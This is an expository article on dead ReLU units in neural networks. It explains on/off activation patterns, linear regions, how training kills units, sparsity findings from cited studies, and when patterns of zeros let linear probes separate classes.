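# Dead neurons in ReLU layers and how patterns of zeros split a representation

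## What does it mean for a ReLU unit to be dead on an input?

A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is a component of an artificial neural network that leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Alston Householder described the function in 1941 as an abstraction of biological nerve nets, Kunihiko Fukushima used it for visual feature extraction in 1969, and it became common in machine learning around 2010. Engineers call a unit dead when it outputs zero on every input, and they worry about such units because training can no longer adjust them. Researchers who study the inner workings of networks call a unit dead on a particular input when it outputs zero on that input. They look at which units are dead because the pattern changes from input to input and may separate one kind of input from another.

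### From an input to a string of ones and zeros

A neural network takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture, and transforms it in a series of layers. Each layer consists of units, also called neurons. A unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, and then adds one more number, its bias. The result is the unit's pre-activation. For an input x, weights w and bias b it is

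z = w · x + b,

and a ReLU unit outputs max(0, z). Training sets the weights and biases. Once training ends they stay fixed, while the pre-activation still varies with the input.

A unit is on when its pre-activation is positive and off when it is zero or negative. An on unit's magnitude is the size of its output. An off unit outputs exactly zero whether its pre-activation was −0.01 or −100, so it has no magnitude. Counting a pre-activation of exactly zero as off is a convention. Hinz and van de Geer (2021) adopt it in *Deep ReLU Programming* and acknowledge that the choice is arbitrary, since the output is zero either way.

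Take a layer of three units that receives two numbers, x1 and x2, and suppose that every input in the dataset lies in the unit square, so that both numbers are between 0 and 1. The three pre-activations are

- unit 1: x1 + x2 − 1
- unit 2: x1 − x2
- unit 3: −x1 − x2 − 0.5

The layer's on/off pattern has a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each unit that is off. The first four inputs below come from the square, and the last lies outside it.

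| Input (x1, x2) | Pre-activations | Outputs | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5) | 0.5, 0.5, −2 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 110 |
| (0.4, 0.9) | 0.3, −0.5, −1.8 | 0.3, 0, 0 | 100 |
| (0.6, 0.1) | −0.3, 0.5, −1.2 | 0, 0.5, 0 | 010 |
| (0.2, 0.4) | −0.4, −0.2, −1.1 | 0, 0, 0 | 000 |
| (−1, −1) | −3, 0, 1.5 | 0, 0, 1.5 | 001 |

Unit 1 switches state along the line x1 + x2 = 1 and unit 2 along the line x1 = x2. These lines are the diagonals of the square, so they cut it into four triangles, one for each pattern. With three inputs the boundary is a plane, and with more it is a hyperplane, a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the space around it. Every first-layer unit with at least one non-zero weight cuts the input space in two. Rister and Rubin (2020), in *Probabilistic bounds on neuron death in deep rectifier networks*, call the off side the unit's "dead set".

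Unlike the other units, unit 3 is off everywhere in the square. Its highest pre-activation there is −0.5, at the corner (0, 0). It turns on outside the square, for example at (−1, −1).

### Three conditions under one name

The table contains two conditions that people call "dead", and training adds a third.

A unit that is off for an input is also called dead on that input. Units 1 and 2 are off at (0.2, 0.4) and on at (1, 0.5). This is normal. A unit that was never off would compute only a weighted sum, and a network made entirely of such units would be equivalent to a single weighted sum.

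A unit can also be dead across a dataset, which means it is off on every input in a given collection, as unit 3 is on the unit square. Whether a unit is dead in this sense depends on the collection as well as the unit. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) ran the OPT language models on more than 20 million tokens (words and fragments of words) and called a unit dead if it never switched on. They left open whether such units were "completely dead", meaning that no input could activate them, or responded to patterns too rare to appear in those tokens.

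Finally, a unit can be permanently dead, meaning it is off on every training input. Training then has no signal with which to change its weights, so it rarely recovers. *Maxwell's Demon at Work* (Dufort-Labbé, D'Oro and colleagues, 2024) calls a neuron "inactive" if it outputs zero on the entire training set, and "dead" if it becomes inactive during training and remains so. Because checking the entire training set takes a lot of computation, the paper infers death from a sample of 512 training examples, or 2,048 for the large image collection ImageNet, and reports that this was sufficient for its purposes.

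A first-layer unit with a non-zero weight is on for some input if its inputs can take any value, because moving far enough in the direction of its weights always makes the pre-activation positive. A deeper unit receives the outputs of other ReLU units, which are never negative, so it is off on every input if it has no positive weight and no positive bias. Rister and Rubin build one of their bounds on this case. *Synaptic Stripping* (2023), a paper on reviving dead neurons, gives a version with positive inputs and negative weights but leaves out the bias, and a large enough positive bias would turn the unit on for small inputs.

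Much writing blurs these conditions. Google's *Best practices*, a page from its machine-learning course, warns that a ReLU unit can get stuck once its weighted sum falls below 0. The course notes *The RELU function family* likewise describe a neuron as "unlikely to come back to life" after an update makes its weighted sum negative. Neither passage specifies which inputs make the sum negative, which determines whether the unit is stuck. Rister and Rubin show that if a unit's starting weights and bias come from a distribution symmetric around zero, the unit is off on any given input with probability one half. If one negative sum were enough to trap a unit, about half of a new network would be trapped at the first example. A lecture slide by Li, Adeli and Durante (2024) for a Stanford course avoids the problem by showing an active and a dead ReLU beside a whole cloud of data. The dead one "will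 never activate", and therefore never updates.

Research papers also differ in what they call dead. The survey *Deep Learning Activation Functions* (2024) defines a dead neuron as one that outputs zero for all inputs, but a few lines later treats inactivity on "many inputs" as effectively the same problem. Douglas and Yu (2018), in *Why ReLU Units Sometimes Die*, use "dying" more loosely still, for units with near-zero outputs, and study the probability that a unit is on. Lederer (2021), in *Activation Functions in Artificial Neural Networks*, reserves "dead" for nodes that are inactive during all or almost all of training. Yet the same passage says that dead nodes are common in optimisation steps and rarely stay dead throughout, which makes sense only if "dead" there means off at one step. His toy network has a single ReLU unit with pre-activation γ·tanh(θx), which changes sign when x does.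 For fixed, non-zero γ and θ, if the unit is off at a non-zero input x, it is on at −x.

So a percentage of "dead" units means very little until one knows which inputs the authors counted over.

### The pattern as a switchboard

The on/off pattern also gives a compact formula for the layer. Put the weights of the three units in the rows of a matrix W, and their biases in a vector b. For each input x, let D(x) be the diagonal matrix with the on/off pattern along its diagonal and zeros everywhere else. The layer's output is then

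h = D(x)(Wx + b).

Multiplying by D(x) keeps the pre-activations of the on units and sets the others to zero, which is what ReLU does. At (1, 0.5) the diagonal is (1, 1, 0), so h = (x1 + x2 − 1, x1 − x2, 0). The same expression holds throughout that triangle, because D(x) changes only when the input crosses a boundary.

Now let the network compute a single output from the layer, say y = 2h1 − h2 + 3h3. In each triangle this becomes an ordinary linear formula:

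- pattern 110: y = x1 + 3x2 − 2
- pattern 100: y = 2x1 + 2x2 − 2
- pattern 010: y = x2 − x1
- pattern 000: y = 0

The network is linear on each piece but not overall, and its output doesn't jump where the pieces meet. ("Linear" here allows for an added constant; the precise term is "affine".) The weight of 3 on unit 3 has no effect anywhere in the square.

The same reasoning works for a deep network. With two layers the output of the second is

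h⁽²⁾ = D⁽²⁾(x)(W⁽²⁾D⁽¹⁾(x)(W⁽¹⁾x + b⁽¹⁾) + b⁽²⁾).

Once both diagonal matrices are fixed, the expression multiplies out to one matrix times x plus one constant vector. Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues (2020), in *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks*, extend this to any number of layers and derive the weights of the resulting "local linear model". Inputs share this model if they have the same pattern in every layer. If two inputs have the same pattern only in the first layer, the same linear map applies to both up to that layer's output, but the maps may differ after that.

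A linear region is the set of inputs that share a full pattern. It is always convex with flat sides, even though the boundary of a single deeper unit need not be flat. Hinz and van de Geer give an example with two first-layer units, x1 − x2 and x1 + x2, and one second-layer unit that adds their outputs and subtracts 1. The second-layer unit's boundary is a line with two kinks, one where each first-layer unit switches off.

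Some patterns of ones and zeros cannot occur. In the three-unit layer, units 1 and 3 are never on together, because x1 + x2 cannot be both above 1 and below −0.5. Six of the eight patterns occur on the whole plane, and four occur on the square. Sudjianto and colleagues work through a network with two units in its first layer and four in its second. Six units could produce 64 patterns, but this network produces 22 regions on the square from −1 to 1. One region covers the whole area where both first-layer units are off. The network's output is constant there because, with the whole first layer at zero, only the later biases determine it.

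### What an off unit passes on, and what its zero still reveals

The next layer multiplies each output it receives by a weight and adds up the results, so a unit whose output is zero contributes zero to every sum, whatever the weights are. Voita and colleagues describe the same thing inside a transformer, the design behind current language models, where layers add their results to a running total called the residual stream. Each unit adds its own fixed vector to this total, scaled by the unit's output, so a unit that is off adds nothing.

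The traffic in the other direction stops too. Training scores the network's errors with a single number, the loss, and works out for every weight how fast the loss would change if that weight moved a little. This rate is the gradient, and training moves the weights against it. For the weights of unit i, the chain rule gives

∂L/∂wᵢ = (∂L/∂hᵢ) · Dᵢᵢ(x) · x,

where L is the loss and Dᵢᵢ(x) is the unit's entry in the on/off pattern. If the unit is off, that entry is zero and so is the gradient. (At exactly z = 0 the derivative does not exist, and Rister and Rubin adopt the convention that it is zero.) A slight change in the unit's weights would leave its pre-activation negative and its output at zero, so it could not affect the loss. The gradient with respect to the bias vanishes for the same reason, and no gradient flows through the unit to earlier layers. Even the weights that lead out of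 it receive none from this input, because their gradient is proportional to the unit's output.

So far we have considered a single input, but training sums or averages gradients over many. An input that leaves a unit off adds zero to the sum. Unit 1 gets no gradient at (0.2, 0.4) but can get one at (1, 0.5). Unit 3 gets no gradient from any training input in the unit square, and because it is in the first layer, changes elsewhere in the network can't alter its inputs. A deeper unit is slightly more likely to become active again, because the layers before it are still training and may shift its inputs back across its boundary.

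An off unit still gives information about the input, as long as the unit is on for some other input. If unit 1 outputs zero, then x1 + x2 is at most 1. If units 1 and 2 both output zero, the input lies in one particular triangle, a quarter of the square. *ReLU Code Space* (Shepeleva, Zellinger and colleagues, 2020) uses zeros this way to reconstruct the region that belongs to a pattern, with each unit supplying one inequality whether it is on or off. An off unit shows only which side of its boundary the input lies on, while an on unit's output also gives the exact value of the weighted sum, and therefore the distance from the boundary.

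A later unit can use this. Suppose a unit in the next layer has a bias of 0.1, a weight of −1 on the output of unit 1, and weights of zero on the other two. Its pre-activation is 0.1 − h1, so it outputs 0.1 when unit 1 is off and zero when unit 1's output is above 0.1. When unit 1 is off, it adds nothing to the sum, and the later unit stays on because nothing is subtracted from its bias.

In the language models studied by Voita and colleagues, some units in the early layers activate almost only when the current token belongs to a small group, such as "weather" with and without a capital letter or a preceding space. If such a unit outputs zero, the current token is very probably not in that group. This is not certain, because a unit could count as a token detector if it responded at least 95% of the time a token was present. The zero also gives little information, since most tokens are outside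 the group anyway. A unit that is dead across the dataset gives none, because it outputs zero on every input and so cannot distinguish one from another.

### Features and linear probes

Sums and differences of two coordinates are easy to inspect, but the interesting properties in a trained network are ones like "mentions a country" or "is a question". A property of the input that a network represents is called a feature. A feature may be spread over many units rather than having its own, so researchers need a way to test whether a layer contains it.

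The usual test is a linear probe, which Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. Researchers run many labelled inputs through the network, record a layer's activations (the outputs of its units), and train a simple classifier to predict the label from them. *LPASS* (2025), a paper on finding vulnerabilities in code, gives the number of lines in a piece of code as an example of what a probe might predict. For a yes/no feature, the probe computes a weighted sum of the activations and compares it with a threshold. Training searches for what Perduta (2026), in *BlueDot Technical AI Safety Puzzle submission*, calls "one flat wall" with the yes cases on one side and the no cases on the other.

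If a probe succeeds, the feature is linearly readable at that layer. If it fails, the layer may have lost the information, or it may hold the information in a shape that no flat boundary separates. *One axis and two features*, another 2026 solution to the BlueDot puzzle, trains a small non-linear classifier next to each linear probe to distinguish these cases. If the classifier succeeds where the probe fails, the information is still there.

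The three-unit layer shows how a ReLU can make a probe fail. Let the feature be "x1 + x2 is greater than 0.6". Before the ReLU, a linear probe can detect it perfectly from unit 3 alone, whose pre-activation is below −1.1 exactly when the feature is present. After the ReLU, unit 3 is zero on the whole square, so it gives a probe no information. The other units do not make up for the loss. The inputs (0.2, 0.3) and (0.2, 0.7) both give the output (0, 0, 0), although only the second has the feature, so no classifier, even a non-linear one, can tell them apart. In the BlueDot puzzle, Perduta found that 53 of a layer's 64 units had negative pre-activations on nearly every sentence. The ReLU there removed the copy of the "country" feature that a linear probe could read, but left another that a non-linear classifier could still find.

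## How many units are off in a trained ReLU network, and why?

In the BlueDot layer, 83% of the units were off on nearly every sentence, far more than in an untrained network. With symmetric random weights and zero biases, about half of a layer's units are off on any nonzero input, because reversing the signs of a unit's weights reverses the sign of its pre-activation, and both versions are equally likely.

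Different inputs turn off different halves of the units, so few units start out dead across a dataset. Wild and Anderson (2024), in *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers*, trained a six-layer transformer with 32,768 ReLU units per layer on web text. They counted the units that came on at least once in a batch of 8,192 tokens. In the first training batch, 97.0% of the first layer's units came on, and the share fell steadily with depth to 87.5% in the last layer.

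The inputs to a layer resemble one another. If they all share a large common component, its product with a unit's weights can hold the pre-activation below zero for all of them. If the 8,192 inputs had instead acted like independent coin flips, practically every unit would have come on at least once. Wild and Anderson suggest a similar reason for the fall with depth. Since all layers had the same kind of random weights, they infer that the earlier layers shifted the inputs to the later ones in a way that favours zeros.

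### Units that are off for every possible input

Some units are off from the start, whatever the input. Brownlowe, Cornwell and colleagues calculated how often this happens in the second layer of a fully connected network in *Stably Unactivated Neurons in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025). They call a unit stably unactivated if it outputs zero on every possible input and would still do so after any sufficiently small change to the network's weights and biases. The second layer is the first that can contain such units, because a first-layer unit with a non-zero weight can't be stably unactivated.

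Let the network have n₀ inputs and n₁ units in its first layer. Within each layer, the weights and biases are independent draws from one distribution symmetric around zero. For any one second-layer unit, the probability of being stably unactivated is exactly

- 1/2^(n₁+1) if n₁ ≤ n₀
- (2^n₀ + 1)/4^(n₀+1) if n₁ = n₀ + 1.

The first result holds because, when the first layer has no more units than the network has inputs, its outputs can take any combination of non-negative values. A second-layer unit with even one positive weight therefore turns on for any input that makes the matching first-layer output large enough and leaves the others at zero. A second-layer unit with a positive bias turns on when the whole first layer is off. Only a unit whose bias and n₁ weights are all negative stays off for every input, and each of these n₁ + 1 numbers is negative with probability one half.

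With one more first-layer unit, some combinations of outputs become unreachable, and a few units with positive weights also stay off everywhere. For two inputs and three first-layer units, the probability that a unit stays off everywhere is 5/64, and 4/64 of that comes from the all-negative case.

Random biases are essential here. If every bias starts at zero and n₁ ≤ n₀, a second-layer unit outputs zero everywhere with probability 1/2^n₁. This is not stable, because even a tiny positive bias would turn the unit on for inputs where every first-layer unit is off.

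For wider first layers, Brownlowe and colleagues conjecture but have not proved that the probability stays above some constant divided by 4^n₀, however wide the layer becomes. They support this with simulations of networks with two to seven inputs, but their test samples inputs rather than checking them all, so it can err in both directions. They prove that adding layers in front raises the probability. They also read a 2020 proof by Lu Lu and colleagues as implying that, if no layer exceeds a fixed width, a sufficiently deep network almost certainly contains a layer consisting entirely of such units.

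These probabilities are tiny in a network of ordinary width. With 100 inputs and 100 first-layer units, the probability is 1 in 2^101. Most units that are silent over a real dataset are silent because the data cover a small part of the input space or because training silenced them.

### What pushes the share up

Lowering a unit's bias lowers its pre-activation by the same amount on every input. If the pre-activations are normally distributed around zero, lowering the bias by one standard deviation raises the share of inputs that leave the unit off from 50% to 84%, and lowering it by two raises the share to 98%. The shift can be small in absolute terms. Jeong and Kim (2026), in *How Does Fourier Analysis Network Work?*, trained small networks to distinguish noisy sine waves from pure noise. In the convolutional layers, which apply the same weights at each position along the signal, the pre-activations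 had a mean near zero and a standard deviation of about 0.45. If they were normally distributed, lowering a unit's bias by 0.45 would leave it off on about 84% of inputs.

An L1 penalty also pushes outputs toward zero by adding the average absolute activation, multiplied by a coefficient, to the loss. While a unit is on, the penalty's gradient with respect to its output is constant, however small the output is. (A squared penalty's gradient would shrink with the output.) The output therefore keeps falling until it reaches zero, unless the rest of the loss offsets this gradient.

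In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. Each layer has 5,632 ReLU units that act as gates. The network multiplies each unit's output by a second weighted sum, and the penalty applies to the product. At their recommended coefficient of 2 × 10⁻⁵, an average of 29 units per layer were on for each token, about 0.5%. Mean accuracy on seven reasoning and common-sense tests was 46.2%, against 46.4% without the penalty. A coefficient of 3 × 10⁻⁵ lowered accuracy to 44.8%.

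The unpenalised model was already sparse, with 911 units on per layer and 84% off, although the text describes this only as "more than 20% sparsity". In 2022, Zonglin Li and colleagues had found the same tendency in trained ReLU transformers of several designs and named it the "lazy neuron phenomenon". Wild and Anderson also trained without a penalty on activations, and by the end between 2.6% and 7.1% of each layer's units were on for an average token. The share of units that were on began to fall early in training, in the last layer, and the decline then spread towards the first.

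It is less clear why ordinary training does this. Wild and Anderson propose that layers encode features in ways that range between two extremes. At one extreme, every unit is on for every token and the information lies in the magnitudes. At the other, each unit is on for only a few tokens and the information lies in which units are on. They place the last layers nearer the second extreme because units there come on so rarely. This remains a hypothesis because they measured how often units came on but not what the units responded to.

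### How one update can kill a unit

Unit 1 of the earlier three-unit layer has pre-activation x1 + x2 − 1 and is on for half of the unit square. Suppose a training step uses the input (1, 0.5), where the unit outputs 0.5, and ∂L/∂h = 1, so lowering the output would lower the loss. Gradient descent then subtracts the learning rate η times the input from the weights, and η from the bias.

With η = 0.1, the pre-activation becomes 0.9x1 + 0.95x2 − 1.1. The unit is then on for about a third of the square, and later examples can still reverse the change. With η = 1, the pre-activation becomes 0.5x2 − 2, which is at most −1.5 on the square, so the unit is permanently dead after one step. In this example, any learning rate of 0.4 or more has the same result.

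A single example can do so much damage because the inputs point in similar directions. If g is the gradient with respect to the unit's output, an update at x changes the pre-activation at another input x′ by

−ηg(x · x′ + 1).

When all inputs are non-negative, as they are for any unit fed directly by another ReLU layer, the dot product x · x′ of two inputs is never negative. A step that lowers the unit's pre-activation at one input therefore lowers it at all of them.

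Once a unit is off for all the data, it receives no gradient. Tavory and Feder (2026), in *Fisher Simplicity in Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks and Multilayer Perceptrons*, say such a unit has zero Fisher information, meaning that no small change to its incoming weights, bias or outgoing weight alters the model's predictions on that data. A small weight doesn't have this effect by itself, because even a weight of exactly zero can still receive a gradient and grow if it leads into a unit that is on.

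Other parts of the training procedure seldom revive a dead unit. Momentum, which carries earlier gradients into later steps, can push the unit's parameters further in the direction that turned it off. Weight decay shrinks parameters towards zero, but if it shrinks the weights and the bias by the same factor, every pre-activation keeps its sign. For example, halving 0.5x2 − 2 gives 0.25x2 − 1, which is still negative on the whole square.

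Changes in earlier layers can still revive a deeper unit, and Wild and Anderson found that a far larger share of units came back on in the last layer than in the first. In the last layer, 12.5% of units were off throughout the first batch, and nearly all of them (12.2% of the layer) were on at some point in a batch at the end of training. In the first layer, 3.0% of units were off throughout the first batch, and few of them (0.05% of the layer) were on in the later one. Some of the apparent revivals may be units that were never dead, since 8,192 tokens could easily include none that activate a rarely active unit.

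By 50,000 steps into a run of a million, few of the units that were off would later revive. Forcing the units that were off throughout one batch at that point, about 30% of the total, to zero for the rest of training gave accuracy statistically no different from that of an unaltered run. Forcing the same number of randomly chosen units to zero made performance collapse.

### Are the deaths accidents?

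The usual explanation is that units die by accident, when an unusual batch produces a large gradient and the learning rate turns it into a step so large that no input can turn the unit on afterwards. Small networks lose many units. When Jeong and Kim trained a ReLU network to identify 90 people from their heartbeats, 75% of the units in its first dense (fully connected) layer were off on all the training data. Adding batch normalisation, which re-centres and rescales activations over each batch, reduced this to 52.5%. In the simpler sine-wave task, averaged over 20 runs, the share of dead units rose from zero in the first two layers to 37% in the dense layer near the end. We cannot tell from these figures whether single large steps killed the units.

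Wild and Anderson doubt the accident explanation. Few units in their transformer turned off in the first 8,000 steps, which included the peak learning rate, and many did soon afterwards. They argue that accidents would have been most frequent when the updates were largest. The timing is weaker evidence than it seems, because the learning rate may still have been near its peak when most of the units died. It rose for 5,000 steps and then fell along a cosine curve. If that curve spanned the whole million steps, the rate at step 50,000 was still above 99% of its peak.

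Varying the peak learning rate doesn't settle whether units die by accident either. As the rate rose from 0.001 to 0.002 and 0.003, the share of first-layer units in use fell from 37.4% to 24.8% and 13.3%, as expected if the deaths are accidental. But at 0.005 the share rose to 19.9%, and in the third layer it rose with each increase in the rate. Some of this variation may be due to chance, because another run at the standard rate of 0.003 left 22.7% of the first layer in use instead of 13.3%.

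After that other run, Wild and Anderson counted the units each layer had used, then trained a new network with each layer cut to that number. The first layer, now with 7,455 units, used only 1,364 of them, or 18%, and the network performed substantially worse. Roughly the same fraction of each layer went unused both times. If the first network had left units unused only because it had more than it needed, the second should have used all of its units. Wild and Anderson suggest that only a certain fraction of the random starting units suits the features a layer tends to learn, which would mean that units don't die purely by chance. They did not test the idea further.

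### Sparse on each input, or dead across the dataset

Even if very few of a layer's units are on for each token, nearly all of them may be on for at least one token in a batch, as in the last two layers of the same transformer. In the table below, the second column describes the first batch of training, and the other columns describe the trained network.

| Layer | On somewhere in the first batch | On for an average token | On somewhere in a 512-token sequence | On somewhere in an 8,192-token batch |
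|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.0% | 4.1% | 12.2% | 13.3% |
| 2 | 93.2% | 6.8% | 71.7% | 79.3% |
| 3 | 90.9% | 7.1% | 58.8% | 71.0% |
| 4 | 89.0% | 6.4% | 54.2% | 73.0% |
| 5 | 88.2% | 2.6% | 50.7% | 86.1% |
| 6 | 87.5% | 3.0% | 58.0% | 95.6% |

Layers 5 and 6 have the fewest units on per token but use the most units over a batch. Layer 1 doesn't fit this pattern, since it uses by far the fewest units over a batch even though it is also fairly sparse per token. Wild and Anderson report a correlation of −0.15 between the two measures, but six layers are too few for this to mean much.

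The first and last layers are almost equally sparse by the usual per-token measure, with 96% and 97% of units off, but their zeros are distributed differently. In layer 1, most zeros come from units that are off for all 8,192 tokens in the batch and so cannot help split it into groups. The remaining units are on for 31% of tokens on average. In layer 6, hardly any unit is off for the whole batch, and the average unit in use is on for about 3% of tokens. Each of these units splits the batch into a small group of tokens that turn it on and a large group that do not.

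The L1-trained models confirm that sparsity and death can vary separately. Cetin and colleagues count a unit as dead if it stays off for one whole training step, just over a million tokens. At the recommended penalty, more than 30% of units were dead by this measure, most of them from early in training, and stronger penalties produced more dead units. They describe these units as permanently inactive, but being off for one step doesn't establish that. To revive them, they replaced the incoming weights of each dead unit after every step with a mixture of 90% old weights and 10% new random noise. This left almost no dead units, but the average number of units on per token stayed at 29. Accuracy was 46.6% with this change and 46.2% without it, a difference too small to support much of a conclusion.

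There are about 6 × 10⁷⁷ ways to choose 29 units out of 5,632, so even this few could distinguish many inputs. If 30% of the layer is dead, about 2 × 10⁷³ ways remain. The geometry of the layer rules out many of these patterns, and we can't tell from the count whether the ones that do occur correspond to a class.

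## How can a pattern of zeros separate two classes?

Zeros can correspond to a class in several ways, and a linear probe can detect only some of them. Layers of one or two units are enough to show the differences.

### Two units that compute XOR

The exclusive or (XOR) of two binary inputs is 1 when they differ and 0 when they are equal. No weighted sum with a threshold can compute it. For any f(x1, x2) = w1x1 + w2x2 + b,

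f(0, 0) + f(1, 1) = f(1, 0) + f(0, 1),

because both sides equal w1 + w2 + 2b. If f were positive at the two unequal inputs and zero or negative at the two equal ones, the right side would be positive and the left side would not.

A layer of two ReLU units removes the obstacle. Let

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2) and h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1).

| Input (x1, x2) | Pre-activations | Outputs | Pattern | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
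| (0, 0) | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 00 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 00 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1, −1 | 1, 0 | 10 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | −1, 1 | 0, 1 | 01 | 1 |

Equal inputs leave both units off, and unequal inputs turn exactly one of them on. The sum h1 + h2 therefore equals the XOR of the inputs, and a linear probe with a threshold of 0.5 classifies every input correctly.

A linear probe cannot separate the two classes from the pre-activations. The two pre-activations are always opposites, so every weighted sum of them is a multiple of x1 − x2. That difference is 0 for equal inputs and 1 or −1 for unequal ones, so the equal inputs lie between the unequal ones. After the ReLU, one unit is nonzero only when the difference is positive, and the other only when it is negative. Adding their outputs gives |x1 − x2|, which is 0 for equal inputs and 1 for unequal ones. Both units are necessary because without h2, the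 input (0, 1) would give the same output as (0, 0).

Networks can learn such pairs without any labels. In *Switched linear coding with rectified linear autoencoders*, Johnson and Corcoran (2013) trained autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their own input. On three-dimensional Gaussian data, an autoencoder with six ReLU units learned pairs of units with opposite weights, so half of the units were off in any region. An autoencoder with only three units had no extra units to form pairs. Its boundaries tended to move to the edges of the data and form a box around it, so the units were on for nearly every input and their zeros separated very little. Many of the units that Johnson and Corcoran trained on images of handwritten digits also had a near-opposite partner. A pair is useful for reconstruction because h1 − h2 recovers the signed difference x1 − x2. As a by-product, h1 + h2 separates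 equal from unequal inputs.

### When the pattern and the probe disagree

Suppose one class produces the patterns 00 and 11, the other produces 10 and 01, and an on unit always outputs 1. A list of the four patterns and their classes is enough to identify the class without error. But the layer's outputs are (0, 0) and (1, 1) for one class and (1, 0) and (0, 1) for the other. This is the XOR problem again, in the layer's outputs instead of its inputs, and the same equation shows that no linear probe can solve it. The class depends on parity, which is whether the number of on units is even or odd.

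The equal magnitudes matter. If inputs that turn both units on produced only 0.3 in each, h1 + h2 would be 0 or 0.6 for the even class and 1 for the odd class, so a threshold of 0.8 would separate the classes.

Parity is also awkward for any method that compares patterns by similarity. Shepeleva and colleagues measure the distance between two patterns by counting the units whose states differ (the Hamming distance). The pattern 00 is at distance 1 from 10 and 01, but at distance 2 from 11, the other pattern in its own class. Every pattern's nearest neighbours belong to the opposite class. Except for special choices of weights, two patterns at distance 1 belong to regions that share a flat boundary, so an input that crosses any one boundary changes class.

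Two classes can also differ only in the magnitude of a unit's output. If a unit outputs between 0.2 and 0.4 for one class and between 0.8 and 1 for the other, it is on for every input, so its on/off state carries no information about the class. A linear probe with a threshold of 0.6 on the unit's output still separates the classes perfectly.

When all inputs share a pattern of zeros, the switchboard matrix D is the same for every input, so any weighted sum of the layer's outputs is also a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. A linear probe can therefore read a feature after the layer only if a linear probe could already read it before the layer. XOR became readable only because its four inputs have three different patterns.

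### If some unit in a set is on

In the XOR example, an input belongs to the "unequal" class exactly when at least one of the two units is on. This kind of rule generalises. Take any set S of units in a ReLU layer, and add up their outputs:

s(x) = Σ hᵢ(x), summed over the units i in S.

On a finite dataset, the rule "some unit in S is on" agrees with the linear rule "s(x) is greater than τ" for every input, provided the positive threshold τ is small enough.

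- If every unit in S is off for an input, every term is zero and s(x) = 0.
- If some unit in S is on, its term is positive. No other term can cancel it, because ReLU outputs are never negative, so s(x) > 0.
- The dataset is finite, so the positive values of s(x) have a smallest member, m. Set τ = m/2. Every input that turns on a unit in S then has a sum above τ, and every other input has a sum of zero. (If no input turns on any unit in S, any positive τ will do.)

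A linear probe can therefore always recover an exact split of this kind. It can use a weight of 1 on each unit in S, 0 on the rest, and the threshold τ. If the class consists of the inputs that leave every unit in S off, the same sum works with the inequality reversed.

The data must be finite only to guarantee a margin. With infinitely many inputs, the positive sums may come arbitrarily close to zero, leaving no positive threshold below all of them. In that case, the rule s(x) > 0 is still exact, but there is no gap between the classes. Similarly, a new input may activate a unit in S so weakly that its sum falls below the τ chosen for the old data.

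If no flat boundary separates the classes in the layer's outputs, then no non-empty set S can separate them exactly either. This contrapositive is more useful in practice because a layer of 64 units has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ such sets, too many to check one at a time. In the BlueDot puzzle, no flat boundary seems to separate the classes for "country" after the ReLU.

The proof does not apply to the rule "every unit in S is on". Suppose one class gives the output (1, 1), and the other gives (2, 0) and (0, 2). Both units are on only for the first class, so the pattern separates the classes perfectly. But (1, 1) is the midpoint between (2, 0) and (0, 2), and no flat boundary can have both ends of a segment on one side and its midpoint on the other.

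### What a probe at chance leaves open

Most linear probes are logistic regressions, which turn a weighted sum into a probability for each class. Training minimises the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the probe gave to the correct class. This differs from minimising the number of mistakes, and the difference can make a partial split hard to see.

Suppose a single unit outputs 1 for every input in class A, 0 for half of class B and 2 for the other half, and the classes are equally large. Class A lies between the two halves of class B. A rule that assigns an input to class A if the unit is on, and to class B if it is off, is right for all of class A and half of class B, or 75% of the data. This rule is also a flat boundary, since it is the same as a threshold at 0.5 on the unit's output.

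A logistic probe trained on the same data performs at chance. Replacing each output h with 2 − h swaps the two halves of class B and leaves the dataset unchanged. The logistic loss is strictly convex on these data, so it has only one minimum, which the swap must also leave unchanged. The weight on h must therefore be zero. Since the classes are the same size, the bias is also zero, and the probe assigns every input a probability of one half for each class.

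The best logistic weights are zero whenever the two classes have the same mean activation. This happens for parity with equal magnitudes, where both classes average (0.5, 0.5). A logistic probe then gives every point the same probability, even though a straight line that cuts off one corner of the square would classify three of the four points correctly.

If every unit in S is zero for one class and at least one is always on for the other, the class means differ, because the sum over S averages zero in the first class and more than zero in the second. A logistic probe can also bring its loss arbitrarily close to zero by scaling up the weights of a boundary that separates the classes. Each misclassified input adds at least log 2 to the total loss, so a probe whose average loss on n inputs is below (log 2)/n classifies all of them correctly. Reaching that loss may take long training if the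 margin is small, and a strong penalty on large weights may prevent it.

So if a well-trained logistic probe scores at chance on the data, no set of units splits the classes exactly in this way. A set of units could still split them partially, with 75% accuracy as in the example.

### Orthogonal outputs and disjoint units

The zeros of a ReLU layer also show up in the angles between its outputs. Two vectors are orthogonal, or at right angles, when their dot product is zero. For two inputs x and x′, the dot product of the outputs is

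h(x) · h(x′) = h₁(x)h₁(x′) + h₂(x)h₂(x′) + … + hₙ(x)hₙ(x′).

The dot product of a ReLU layer's outputs for two inputs has one term per unit, the product of that unit's two outputs. ReLU outputs are never negative, so no term is negative, and the sum is zero only if every term is zero. A term is zero exactly when its unit is off for at least one of the two inputs. The two output vectors are therefore orthogonal exactly when no unit is on for both inputs.

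Separating two classes by their patterns of zeros depends on the ReLU. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are orthogonal because the products 1 and −1 cancel. After a ReLU they become (1, 1) and (1, 0), whose dot product is 1.

The result extends from pairs of inputs to whole classes. The dot product of two classes' mean outputs, h_A and h_B, is the average of h(x) · h(x′) over all pairs with x in class A and x′ in class B. Each of these products is non-negative, so their average is zero only if they are all zero. The class means are therefore orthogonal exactly when no unit is on for members of both classes.

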